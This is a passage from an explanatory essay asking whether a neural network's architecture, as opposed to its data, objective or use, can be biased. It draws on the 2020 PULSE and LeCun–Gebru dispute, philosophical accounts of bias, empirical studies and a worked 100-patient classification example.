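# Can a neural network architecture be biased, or only its data, objective and use?

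## The parts of a learning system and the dispute of 2020

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Most current systems use neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. These systems often work less well for some groups than for others. A face recognition program, for example, may mistake one Black woman for another more often than it mistakes one white man for another. Researchers usually call such failures bias, but disagree about its source. Some attribute it to the examples and to how people use the software, and consider the network's design as neutral as an empty spreadsheet. Others hold that the design itself can favour some groups, or that it carries values its makers never wrote down.

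The everyday word "algorithm" covers several parts of a system at once, so it helps to take one apart before turning to the dispute.

### From photographs to a passport gate

Take a face matcher, the software at an automatic passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport.

Its **data** are photographs, perhaps several million, each labeled with the person it shows. Somebody chose where to collect them, how to crop them and whom to leave out.

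**Features** are the properties of a photograph that the system compares. Engineers used to design these by hand, for example the distance between the eyes or the texture of small patches of skin. In a modern network, the layers compute features from the raw pixels, and training determines what those features are.

The **architecture** is the network's design before training, which sets how many layers it has, what operation each layer performs and how the layers connect. The matcher's architecture might be a stack of fifty layers that turns a photograph into a list of 512 numbers. The layers contain **weights**, the numbers that training will set. Before training the weights are random, so the list the network produces for any face is useless.

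Training minimizes a quantity called the **objective**, or loss. For the matcher, the loss is small when photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. If the objective is a plain average over the training photographs, a group that supplies 2% of them has only 2% of the weight, so a network can do badly on that group without raising the average much.

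The **optimiser** is the procedure that lowers the objective, usually some version of gradient descent. It calculates which way to change each weight to lower the objective, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. The step size is a hyperparameter, a training setting that people choose.

The architecture and learned weights together make the **trained model**. The **deployed system** at the airport is the trained model plus the camera and its lighting, the officer who deals with rejected travellers, and the threshold for how similar two lists must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine passport holders.

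Someone first decides to build a face matcher. Engineers can then choose the architecture, objective, optimiser and input image size before seeing any photographs. Training sets the weights using the data, and people normally set the threshold afterwards by measuring the trained model's errors. In practice, however, designers try an architecture on a public test set, look at the score, change a layer and try again, so a design nominally chosen before the data may depend heavily on that test set.

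### PULSE and the photograph of Obama

The best-known dispute over these parts began with *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. The problem has no single right answer, because a huge number of different faces shrink to the same blurred image. At its most extreme setting, PULSE enlarges an image from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, so each input pixel stands for 4,096 output pixels. Earlier methods mostly trained a network to minimise the average pixel-by-pixel distance from the true photograph, which favours a blurry average of the possible faces, whereas PULSE picks one realistic face.

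To do this it borrows a face generator, StyleGAN, which researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had already trained on a collection of photographs called Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ). StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN: its training sets a generator, which produces images, against a second network that sorts generated images from real ones. The finished generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into a face. PULSE leaves the weights of G alone and adjusts z. It starts from a random z, generates the face, shrinks it, measures how far the result lies from the blurred input, and moves z by gradient descent to narrow the gap. With DS for the shrinking operation and y for the blurred input, the search is for a z such that

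‖DS(G(z)) − y‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The search also has to stay on the surface of a sphere, because nearly all the random lists used in training the generator lie close to such a surface, and lists from elsewhere tend to give unrealistic faces. A hundred steps take about five seconds. PULSE therefore has no training stage of its own, and whatever detail the blur lacks comes out of StyleGAN.

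On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user released a demonstration that anyone could run. The next day, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, another user posted an image of a white man that it had produced from a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) described similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

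Menon and colleagues, the Duke University team behind PULSE, wrote on the project's page that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset", while allowing for other factors. They then revised the paper, adding a section on four possible causes. The first was that StyleGAN put people of colour in regions outside the sphere that PULSE searches, but the team tried spheres of other sizes and saw no effect. The second was that the search failed more often for some groups. The team tested it on 100 faces per group from FairFace, a collection with roughly equal numbers across seven race labels. It found a matching image for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and between 87% and 90.2% of faces in the other groups. White faces had the second-lowest rate, so failed searches can hardly explain why the output turned white. The third was that suitable faces existed but the search missed them.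 In that case many random starting points should have turned them up, and the team reported that they did not. The remaining possible cause was StyleGAN itself, which produces white faces far more often than others. The team cited a count by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white.

"StyleGAN itself" is a trained model, though, so the finding does not show whether its data or its design is at fault. The revised paper mentions one possible cause in the design. GANs can drop some of the variety in their training data, a failure known as mode collapse, and the team thought this might worsen an existing imbalance.

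They also added a model card, a short standard document that states what a model is for and how well it works across groups. Timnit Gebru, discussed below, helped introduce the format in 2019. The card limits the face version of PULSE to use as an art project and calls it unsuitable for identifying anyone. It also explains that the problem had gone unnoticed because the search had never failed on CelebA HQ, the usual test set for this task, in which almost 90% of the faces are white.

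### LeCun, Gebru and the five sources

On 21 June Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook and a Turing Award winner, replied to a colleague who had called the picture a sign of the dangers of bias in AI. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," LeCun wrote. He said the network made everyone look white because its training pictures were mostly of white people, and that training exactly the same system on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. The tweet made a general statement and a prediction about one system, and most of the argument that followed was about the general statement.

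Timnit Gebru was then technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. She and Joy Buolamwini of MIT had led Gender Shades, a study showing that commercial face analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She answered that "you can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," as quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020). She pointed to a tutorial she had just co-taught at a large computer vision conference. Its message, as quoted by VentureBeat, was that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math," and that engineers have to look at how people use the technology and against whom.

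LeCun came back on 22 June with a thread of seventeen tweets. He had not said that systems are biased *only* when data is biased, he protested; he had meant that in this particular case the bias clearly came from the data. He then listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning systems:

1. the data, and how people collect and format it
2. the features, and how people design them
3. the architecture of the model
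4. the objective function
5. the way people deploy the system

The exchange then turned into a quarrel about manners, and by the end of the month LeCun had left Twitter.

It is a little odd that the argument lasted so long, because LeCun conceded most of what Gebru had asked for in her first reply when he put architecture third and deployment fifth on his list. He kept defending the ranking. Seven years earlier, he wrote, most systems ran on hand-made features, which were a primary cause of bias; now that people feed raw inputs to generic deep networks, data remains as the main source. He also held that choosing one type of network over another would not in itself favour any group of people, which fits poorly with his inclusion of architecture on the list. Maxim Raginsky, another researcher, called the ranking a bold assertion in need of proof, since what a system learns depends on data,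 architecture, training algorithm and loss together. LeCun's preferred remedy was to show the network each category equally often during training. One reply was that this too is an algorithmic choice. That is a fair point, because the remedy changes the training procedure while leaving the photographs the same, which shows how hard it is to separate data from algorithm.

The disagreement was also about who is responsible for addressing bias. LeCun had remarked that bias does more damage in a deployed product than in an academic paper, and suggested that the engineers who build products need to take more care than researchers do. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that research sets the norms for what engineers later deploy, and that nobody should have released PULSE without testing it on people of colour. LeCun denied having suggested that research plays no such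 role. Charles Isbell objected that blaming data lets designers avoid examining their own assumptions. David Ha of Google made a point that also applies to architecture. He argued that as long as the field measures progress on skewed test sets, the skew will enter the inductive biases of the methods that win. Inductive biases are the assumptions that make a method prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

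Gebru's objection was mainly about society beyond the dataset, not about architecture. Andrew Ng gives an example in a letter prompted by the exchange, *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*. Suppose a lender sets the interest on payday loans with a system whose data, algorithm and trained model are all free of unfair discrimination. In California such a loan can cost 459% a year, and in the United States Black borrowers take out a disproportionate share of them, so the system still harms the Black community. Changing the data or the network would not help. Gebru and Denton (2024) go further in *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*. They write that many of the harms they survey have no purely technical remedy, and they want researchers to keep open the option of not building the system at all.

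### Was LeCun right about PULSE?

Later experiments support much of what LeCun said about this one program. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had people label a sample of 1,000 FFHQ photographs and found 69% white faces and 4% Black ones. They also trained a later version of StyleGAN on sets with controlled proportions of Black and white faces. The generated faces kept the proportions of the training set, whichever group was in the majority, which is evidence against the generator itself favouring white faces. However, the imbalance grew with truncation, a common technique that makes pictures look better by pulling each sample towards the average face. At a strong setting, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4% to zero.

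In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the Senegal test. They trained PULSE's generator and four other methods twice, once on the balanced FairFace set and once on a subset that was more than 80% white, and tested them all on equal numbers of faces from each racial group. One of their scores measures how unevenly a method preserves a person's apparent race; zero means it does equally well for every group.

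| Method | Trained on mostly white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| The same, with fairness measures in training | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Posterior Sampling | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DDRM (a diffusion model) | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Balanced data helped every method, and PULSE's score fell by about two thirds. The balanced set was also about four times larger, so balance may not explain all of the improvement. But with balanced training PULSE was the least even of the five methods, and the methods differed enormously in how much the skewed data hurt them. DDRM had by far the worst score with skewed data and nearly the best with balanced data. When the team gave the version of PULSE with balanced training an averaged blur that carried no information about race, it produced no white faces, and a classifier labelled almost all of the faces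 Southeast Asian or Latino.

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) explain how a method can widen a gap it did not create. Suppose 80% of the animals in the training pictures are dogs and 20% are cats, and even the most cat-like blurred picture is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the animal is a dog is then at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A program that always picks the likelier answer will produce a dog every time, so its output will contain no cats even though they make up a fifth of the data. With real pictures in that mix, PULSE turned 80% of cats into dogs and 2% of dogs into cats. The pattern reversed when cats were the majority. Jalal and colleagues' alternative, Posterior Sampling, draws an answer at random in proportion to its probability.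 With a generator trained on the same mix, it made about as many errors on cats as on dogs.

So the data determined which group got worse results, much as LeCun predicted, and the reconstruction method strongly affected how much worse they were. The artist Mario Klingemann had suspected in June 2020 that the method mattered, after he searched the same StyleGAN differently and got more varied faces for the Obama picture. These findings do not show that the architecture is biased, however. Truncation and the search rule are choices people make when using a finished generator, and the five methods in the table differ in so many ways that their scores cannot isolate the effect of network design.

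*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper that cites press reports of the exchange, separates the question of where bias is located from the question of who is morally or legally responsible for it. In 2020 people argued about both together. The question of location is narrower. If the data, objective, optimiser and use stay the same, can the layers, operations and connections that a designer has specified ever be accurately called biased, or does the term apply only to the trained model, the deployed system, or what somebody does with it?

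## What it means to call something biased

People call scales, referees, newspapers and hiring rules biased, but do not always mean the same thing. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that arguments about algorithms suffer because "biased" is sometimes a neutral description and sometimes an accusation. Four senses of the word are common in writing about neural networks. Real systems usually show several at once, but each can occur alone.

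### Four senses

Statistical bias is a tendency to miss the truth in one particular direction. Suppose a rule, or estimator, turns a sample of data into a guess θ̂ about some true quantity θ. Its bias is

Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂] is the average guess over all the samples the rule might have received. A kitchen scale that on average reads 50 grams too heavy has a bias of +50 grams. It learns nothing, it overweighs everybody's flour alike and it treats nobody unfairly, so none of the other senses applies.

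Statistical bias is not always a reason to reject a rule. A standard example, also used in Elder Research's *Do Algorithms Have Bias?*, is the formula for variance, a measure of how spread out numbers are. Suppose a fair coin scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each result lies 1/2 from the average, so the true variance is 1/2 squared, or 1/4. One way to estimate it from two tosses is to average their squared distances from their own mean. Half the time the tosses match and the estimate is 0; otherwise it is 1/4. The average estimate is therefore 1/8, which makes the bias −1/8. The usual correction divides by one less than the number of tosses, which here doubles every estimate, to 0 or 1/2. The average is then exactly 1/4, so the bias is gone. But the corrected estimate is off by 1/4 every time, while the biased one is exactly right half the time.

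Anything that learns has an inductive bias, a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a spring stretches by 2, 4 and 6 centimetres under one, two and three weights. A program that can only fit straight lines finds y = 2x and predicts 8 centimetres for four weights. The curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also passes through all three points, but it predicts 14. The program predicts 8 rather than 14 because it is restricted to straight lines, not because the measurements favour that answer. Under modest loads, a spring's stretch is proportional to the weight, so the program has no statistical bias here, and there are no people for it to treat unequally.

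A disparity is a measured difference between groups in error or outcome. An optician who measures everyone's eyes correctly and gives reading glasses to whoever needs them will give far more pairs to sixty-year-olds than to twenty-year-olds. This is a disparity, even though the optician does not have to generalise from one customer to the next and nobody has reason to complain.

Social bias is a systematic and unfair disadvantage to some people or groups. Of the four kinds of bias, it is the hardest to find without the others, because it normally produces a disparity. But suppose a golf club's rules bar people of one religion from joining, and nobody applies that year. The rule is still unfair to the people it excludes, even though it involves no estimation or learning and the admissions figures show no gap.

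PULSE, the program that turned a blurred photo of Obama into a white man's face, can be called biased in more than one sense. It needs an inductive bias to settle on one face among the many that fit a blurred picture. It also preserves apparent race more reliably for some people than for others, which is a disparity. Calling it socially biased as well requires an argument that this disparity is unfair to somebody.

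In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) treat every bias as a broken symmetry between a model and the world it represents, between the treatment of different groups, or between the way a system reasons and some ideal of reasoning. A system can break one of these symmetries and keep the others. They advise anyone who calls a system biased to state which standard it violates and whether violating it is bad in that setting.

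### Systematic and unfair

Algorithmic bias became a full academic field in the late 1990s, according to Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which cites Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Friedman and Nissenbaum use the word "bias" only for social bias. They define a biased computer system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people or groups in favour of others. They consider discrimination unfair when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

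Friedman and Nissenbaum count an error as bias only if it is both systematic and unfair. A random glitch that corrupts one loan applicant's record may be unfair to the applicant, but it is not systematic. In the 1991 Gulf War, a software error made American Patriot missile batteries less accurate the longer they ran without a restart, and it contributed to the deaths of 28 Americans. That error was systematic, but Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count it as bias because it involved no unfairness between groups.

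Their main example is the software that travel agents used to book flights in the 1980s. American Airlines owned one of the two dominant systems, Sabre, and United owned the other, Apollo. Both ranked the flights that matched a customer's request and favoured journeys on a single airline. A traveller from Phoenix to London, for example, might fly American Airlines to New York and change planes there. Changing to a British carrier was no more trouble than changing to another American Airlines plane, but the systems ranked the British flight lower. Each screen showed only two to five flights, and agents made about 90% of their bookings from the first screen. Foreign airlines with few or no routes inside the United States therefore lost business for a reason that had little to do with the quality of their flights.

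Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases by where they come from. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system, and it can enter through a designer who means no harm. Technical bias comes from technical constraints or from how designers handle them. For example, a small screen forces booking software to show flights in batches, so any ranking puts some airlines on later screens. Emergent bias appears only in use, often because the users or society have changed. A preference for single-airline journeys might be fair to a group of purely domestic carriers but become unfair once foreign carriers join the system.

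A network architecture could most easily show technical bias, because it is a set of technical constraints, such as how much detail an image may contain or which parts of the input a layer can combine. *Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) lists model architecture among the sources of technical bias. An architecture could also take on preexisting bias if its designers keep whichever layers score best on a test set of mostly white faces. Emergent bias arises only with users, and an architecture has none until someone trains and deploys it.

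Friedman and Nissenbaum, however, define bias for working systems that hand out goods and bad outcomes, which an untrained network does not do. Similarly, the small screen's limit of five flights per page does not disfavour British Airways until somebody combines it with a ranking. On their definition, an architecture looks more like a possible source of bias in a system than something that is itself biased. Their typology does not settle whether a source of bias should also be called biased.

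### Bridging a gap or breaking a norm

Philosophers have looked for what all these uses have in common. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, starts from the fact that evidence never settles a conclusion by itself. The human eye receives a flat pattern of light, which many different three-dimensional scenes could have produced. Shown a shaded circle, people see a bump or a hollow depending on where the shading falls, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. That assumption is a bias in Johnson's sense because it leads systematically from evidence that fits several conclusions to one of them. A bias of this kind is not bad in itself. The assumption about light is usually right near the surface of the Earth, but a deep-sea creature that gets its light from cracks in the seabed would do better with the opposite one.

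Johnson's account is functional, meaning that it identifies a bias by the job it does and not by what it is made of. Imagine three evaluators who each turn down Mary for a graduate programme in mathematics. One has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. One sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary somehow seems less suitable. The third is a program that compares applicants with past successes, most of them men. All three move from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", so all three have the same social bias, although only the first holds it as an open belief. The programmers need never have written a rule about women. This makes it easy to attribute bias to machines, and Johnson points out how close the idea is to inductive bias as the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described it in 1980. (Johnson has also argued that learning algorithms cannot be free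 of values, which is a separate and stronger claim.)

By this account every architecture that can learn is biased, since its layers help determine which of the possible generalisations a network will reach. Architectures can therefore be biased, but only trivially, because a design never applied to images of human faces would be biased in exactly the same way.

Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), starts with the sense of bias that people complain about, and defines it as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as the norm of believing what the evidence supports or of treating people with respect. This explains why arguments about bias are hard to settle, since people who accept different norms will each see the other side as biased. Kelly uses the idea of symmetry to account for the biased coin, which nobody blames. A fair coin is equally likely to land heads or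 tails, and a loaded one is not. Many of the biases that do deserve blame also break a symmetry, because they involve treating like cases differently.

The account has trouble with some ordinary mistakes. A critical review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always blames the attacking player for a certain kind of collision that is really the defender's fault, and does so equally often to both teams. This is a systematic departure from the rules, but most people would call the referee incompetent, not biased. Kelly's answer to such cases is that the theory aims to capture the important notion close to the word's ordinary meaning, not every use of the word. The reviewer reasonably thinks the theory is too far from ordinary usage for that answer to work. The symmetry idea does seem to classify the referee correctly as unbiased, because the referee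 treats both teams alike.

Johnson thinks the two accounts complete each other, since breaking a symmetry is one way to choose when the evidence leaves a tie. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many central cases of bias are not best understood as involving a gap in the evidence. A possible example is a judge who convicts someone out of dislike despite conclusive evidence of innocence, which leaves no gap. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense. If Berker is right, "inductive bias" is a technical term that shares only its spelling with the word used as criticism, and nobody should draw moral conclusions from it.

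On Kelly's account, anyone who calls an architecture biased must also name the norm it violates. One candidate is that a network should learn two groups equally well when given equally many and equally clear examples of each. A design that regularly failed to do this would be biased in an objectionable sense, at least where the failure hurts someone. Not every asymmetry in a network would qualify. For example, language models can favour a passage because of its position in a document, but that alone does not disadvantage any group of people.

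### Trained models, and a word that may be too loose

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define algorithmic bias as systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact, relative to some norm, which may be statistical, moral, legal or social. An algorithm can satisfy one norm and violate another. Their running example is a program that predicts which students will succeed at university. If success means good first-year grades, and students from minorities face extra obstacles in their first year, using the predictions to decide admissions will put those students at a disadvantage. Using the same code to decide who gets extra tutoring may help them. Fazelpour and Danks conclude that bias depends on the setting and the goal as well as on the mathematics.

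They also reject the argument that algorithms, like hammers, are neutral tools that people can use in biased ways. They reply that building an algorithm for a decision already treats that decision as worth automating, and that developers tune nearly every algorithm to do well on a measure of success that somebody had to choose.

Fazelpour and Danks state that by "algorithm" they mean the trained predictive model, not the learning procedure. The measure of success belongs to the objective or the evaluation. Someone could therefore accept their argument against treating algorithms as neutral tools, like hammers, and still hold that a fifty-layer network is neutral before anyone has chosen a task for it.

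With so many norms available, "bias" can mean very little. Melissa McCradden, who works on the ethics of AI in health care, writes in *Five views on the foundations of data science* (2026), by Kristal, McCradden and colleagues, that it has perhaps become "the most useless word in data science", since it covers everything from harmless statistical patterns to algorithmic racism. Birhane's encyclopedia entry reports a related complaint from Black feminist scholars and others that such an abstract term makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical accident for which nobody is responsible. Both complaints seem fair, but they count more against using the word without a qualifier than against the separate concepts it covers, which would all need other names if the word were dropped.

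### Scissors: effect, disposition and relation

Even when the sense of "biased" is settled, calling a thing biased can describe what it has done, what it would do under certain conditions, or how it fits a particular use. Ordinary scissors illustrate the difference. A right-handed squeeze also presses the blades sideways against each other, so the paper cuts cleanly. In the left hand, the same squeeze pushes the blades apart, so the paper tends to fold between them.

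If "these scissors are biased" is a claim about effects, it means that left-handers have cut worse with them, which anyone can check by looking at the cut paper. But on this reading a pair still in its packet is unbiased, and a pair in a house of right-handers becomes biased when a left-handed visitor uses it, although the blades have not changed. Effects also depend on luck. A loaded coin can land heads once and tails once in two tosses, just as a fair one can.

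Bias can be understood as a disposition, a property that shows only under certain conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if it fell. Similarly, right-handed scissors still in their packet are biased because the arrangement of their blades would make them cut badly if a left-hander used them normally. People also call a loaded coin biased before anyone tosses it. But if the conditions can be chosen freely, nearly everything is biased against somebody. Scissors for left-handers fail right-handers, and scissors that suit both hands may still fail people with arthritis. A claim that something is biased in this sense is therefore of little use until it specifies the conditions, which should be ones that people can expect to meet. It also helps to name an alternative design that does better under those conditions.

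On the third reading, bias is a relation between a thing and a use, so "these scissors are biased" is as incomplete as "Paris is north". The scissors put left-handed children at a disadvantage if they are the only pair in a mixed classroom, but not if the classroom also has a left-handed pair, or if their only user is a right-handed tailor. Fazelpour and Danks's student program is biased in this sense, and Arriagada-Bruneau argues that bias in AI generally has to be understood through its social setting. This reading also fits social bias best, because unfairness depends on who needs to cut and what else they could use. Its drawback is that a designer can learn nothing from it until someone has described a use.

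If bias is a matter of effects, an architecture on its own is never biased, because an untrained network has served nobody. If bias is a relation between a design and its use, the answer changes with the use, and a general-purpose design may have thousands of uses. The dispositional reading leaves the most room for a substantive finding about an architecture, but an architecture is further from its effects than scissors are. Scissors need only a hand, while an architecture needs data, an objective and an optimiser to become a trained model, which then needs users. A sceptic might object that a trained model's dispositions don't belong to its architecture, just as sand isn't fragile merely because people can melt it into glass.

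That is a good objection to imprecise claims, but the design can still matter. If two architectures are repeatedly trained the same way on the same photographs, and one regularly ends up with a larger gap between groups, the difference in design explains the difference in the gap under those conditions, whether or not anyone calls it bias.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

A rough test for whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still expect different events or recommend different actions. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that the formulas inside algorithms can no more be racist or sexist than y = ax + b can. *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, answers that if x is biased then ax + b will be biased too. Most of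 this dispute disappears without the words "racist", "sexist" and "biased". Both sides can agree that a formula has no attitudes, and that if x runs 10 points too low for one group, the output will be off by 10a points for that group. They would still need to find and correct the error in x, which is hard because people seldom know its size.

Other disputes survive the test. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm gives fewer loans to an ethnic minority. The disparity vanishes when the bank compares people with the same income, assets, education and credit history, but members of the minority do worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. People who agree that there is a disparity and that the algorithm estimates the chance of repayment accurately can still disagree about whether the bank does wrong by using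 it, because they disagree about justice and about whether it is wrong to add to an injustice that others began. The paper argues that people trying to impose demands on others, for instance through regulation, should call an algorithm biased only when nobody could reasonably dispute the moral judgement behind the word. The least demanding reasonable view would then set the standard, which the paper admits many readers may find implausible.

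LeCun and Gebru disagreed partly because they were talking about different things. LeCun meant a disparity in a trained model's output, while Gebru meant social bias in the way people use such models. But LeCun's remark that the choice of network favours nobody is a claim about a disposition, and it stays in dispute even after everyone agrees on their terms. Testing it means keeping the photographs, objective and optimiser the same, swapping the network and measuring the disparity again.

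## The argument that bias comes from data, tested on a small example

In a tweet that The Gradient reproduces, LeCun claimed that the choice of network would not make a system "intrinsically biased towards people of certain types". His examples were logistic regression, a fully connected net and a ConvNet, all working from pixels.

These designs are very different. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. It is the simplest neural network, with no hidden layer between the inputs and the output. A fully connected net has at least one hidden layer, and each unit in a layer receives every number from the layer before. A ConvNet, or convolutional network, slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels.

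Put as strongly as possible, the case for LeCun's claim has three premises:

1. An untrained network decides nothing about anyone.
2. Retraining the same design on other data changes which group it disfavours.
3. Modern designs take raw inputs, such as pixels, and contain no feature that refers to people.

Therefore the bias of a trained system lies in its data.

This is a good argument. Premise 2 describes the ordinary way to look for a cause, which is to hold one thing fixed, vary another and see whether the result changes. Premise 3 explains why the answer might have changed since engineers stopped designing features by hand. LeCun asked, if networks learn their features, "isn't bias largely in the data?" He also said the claim was not about inductive bias, so pointing out that every architecture makes some generalisations more likely than others does not answer it.

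### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1 is not quite true, because an untrained network does produce outputs, and they can be lopsided. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, gave photographs of dogs and cats to small ConvNets with random weights. One design usually called about half the pictures dogs, as one might expect, but another usually put nearly all of them in a single class.

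The two designs differed in two small operations. The even-handed one used the activation function tanh, which outputs both positive and negative numbers, and average pooling, which replaces a patch of values with their mean. The lopsided one used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a patch. Because ReLU's outputs are never negative, their average is above zero. When random weights multiply them, each of the network's outputs gets its own offset, which is much the same for every picture. If the offsets differ by more than the outputs vary from picture to picture, the same class gets the highest output for almost every picture. Adding layers strengthens this effect but does not cause it.

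Training has to undo this initial lean. On a balanced set with two classes, a network that answers "dog" 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time. Francazi and colleagues found that networks with a stronger initial lean took longer to lose it. A later paper, *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), uses "prejudiced" and "neutral" in its subtitle for the two kinds of starting state.

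Still, a defender of neutrality can accept this result. The design affects how lopsided the first guesses are, but the random weights determine which class gets most of them, and over many random starts neither class is favored. Also, nobody uses an untrained network to make decisions about people. The defender only has to revise Premise 1 slightly, to say that before training, a design does not consistently favor one class over another.

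Premise 2 has better support. In PULSE, for example, the version with balanced training produced no white faces from an averaged blur. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) made a much wider comparison in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studying 131 CLIP models that covered 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. CLIP models learn to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers.

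The team measured whether, for example, European American names or faces lay closer to pleasant words and pictures than African American ones did. They expressed each difference as an effect size, the gap between the groups' average associations divided by the spread of the associations. They used a regression to estimate how the effect size varied with the dataset, the architecture, the number of weights and the amount of data. The effect size was 0.61 higher for one family of datasets, and 0.31 to 0.40 higher for seven others, than for a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". No family of architectures made a statistically significant difference.

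This is evidence for the data view, but it has limits. All the text encoders were transformers, and only 17 of the 131 models had convolutional image encoders, so the 55 architectures were less varied than they might appear. The regression also pooled tests about race, gender and age with tests of whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects, which isn't really a social bias. The datasets with the highest scores had been filtered by a neural network to improve performance. Someone had chosen and trained that network, so the data already included the results of an earlier design.

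Some developers hold a simpler form of premise 3. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 72 people who develop, sell, regulate or use medical AI. Most thought bias was a problem. A small group did not, including a developer who said "An image is just an image" and a clinician who said that a rib fracture is the same in everybody. But images can contain information about groups even if the dataset has no column labelled "race". The paper also cites a skin cancer classifier, trained mainly on light-skinned patients, that was about half as accurate on African American patients.

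That example refutes the developer but not LeCun, because the fault is in the choice of photographs. A case from *Fuck the Algorithm* is harder for the argument to explain. For the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The ordering did not use ethnicity and the list of names had no mistakes, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay.

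Alphabetical order shows only that bias in a rule's results need not come from the data just because the rule doesn't mention people. The easiest way to see whether the same can be true of a neural network is to use an example small enough to work out by hand.

### One hundred patients

A clinic wants to use a neural network to predict which of 100 patients are ill. Eighty belong to group A and twenty to group B. The network receives two inputs: x, which is 1 if a test reading is high and 0 if it is low, and g, which is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Half of each group has a high reading. In group A the patients with high readings are ill, while in group B those with low readings are.

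| Group | Reading x | Ill? | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | 40 |
| A | 1 | yes | 40 |
| B | 0 | yes | 10 |
| B | 1 | no | 10 |

A complete reversal is extreme, but milder versions occur. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that men and women with similar conditions can have different symptoms and their illnesses can progress differently. They use the term "aggregation bias" for the result of unsuitably combining such groups in a single model, and they say it arises when the model is built, not when the data is collected.

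Take first a network with no hidden layer. It computes a score

s = w₁x + w₂g + b

and predicts illness if s is above zero. Training can choose any values for the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. To get every patient right, it would need

- b ≤ 0 for A with a low reading
- w₁ + b > 0 for A with a high reading
- w₂ + b > 0 for B with a low reading
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 for B with a high reading

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so the network will get at least one row of the table wrong whatever its weights, even if it is trained on more patients of the same kinds.

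The network can get three of the four rows right. Getting a row of A wrong causes 40 errors and getting a row of B wrong causes 10, so minimising errors means misclassifying half of B and nobody in A. The network can do this in two ways, each with 10 errors. With the score x + g − 0.5, it predicts that everyone in B is ill. With x − g − 0.5, it predicts that nobody in B is ill, so ten sick people go untreated.

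In the data, exactly half of each group is ill. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) makes the general point that a classifier can discriminate even when its training data do not. If a model makes no errors, its predictions have the same disparity as the data, but if it makes errors, the disparity can differ.

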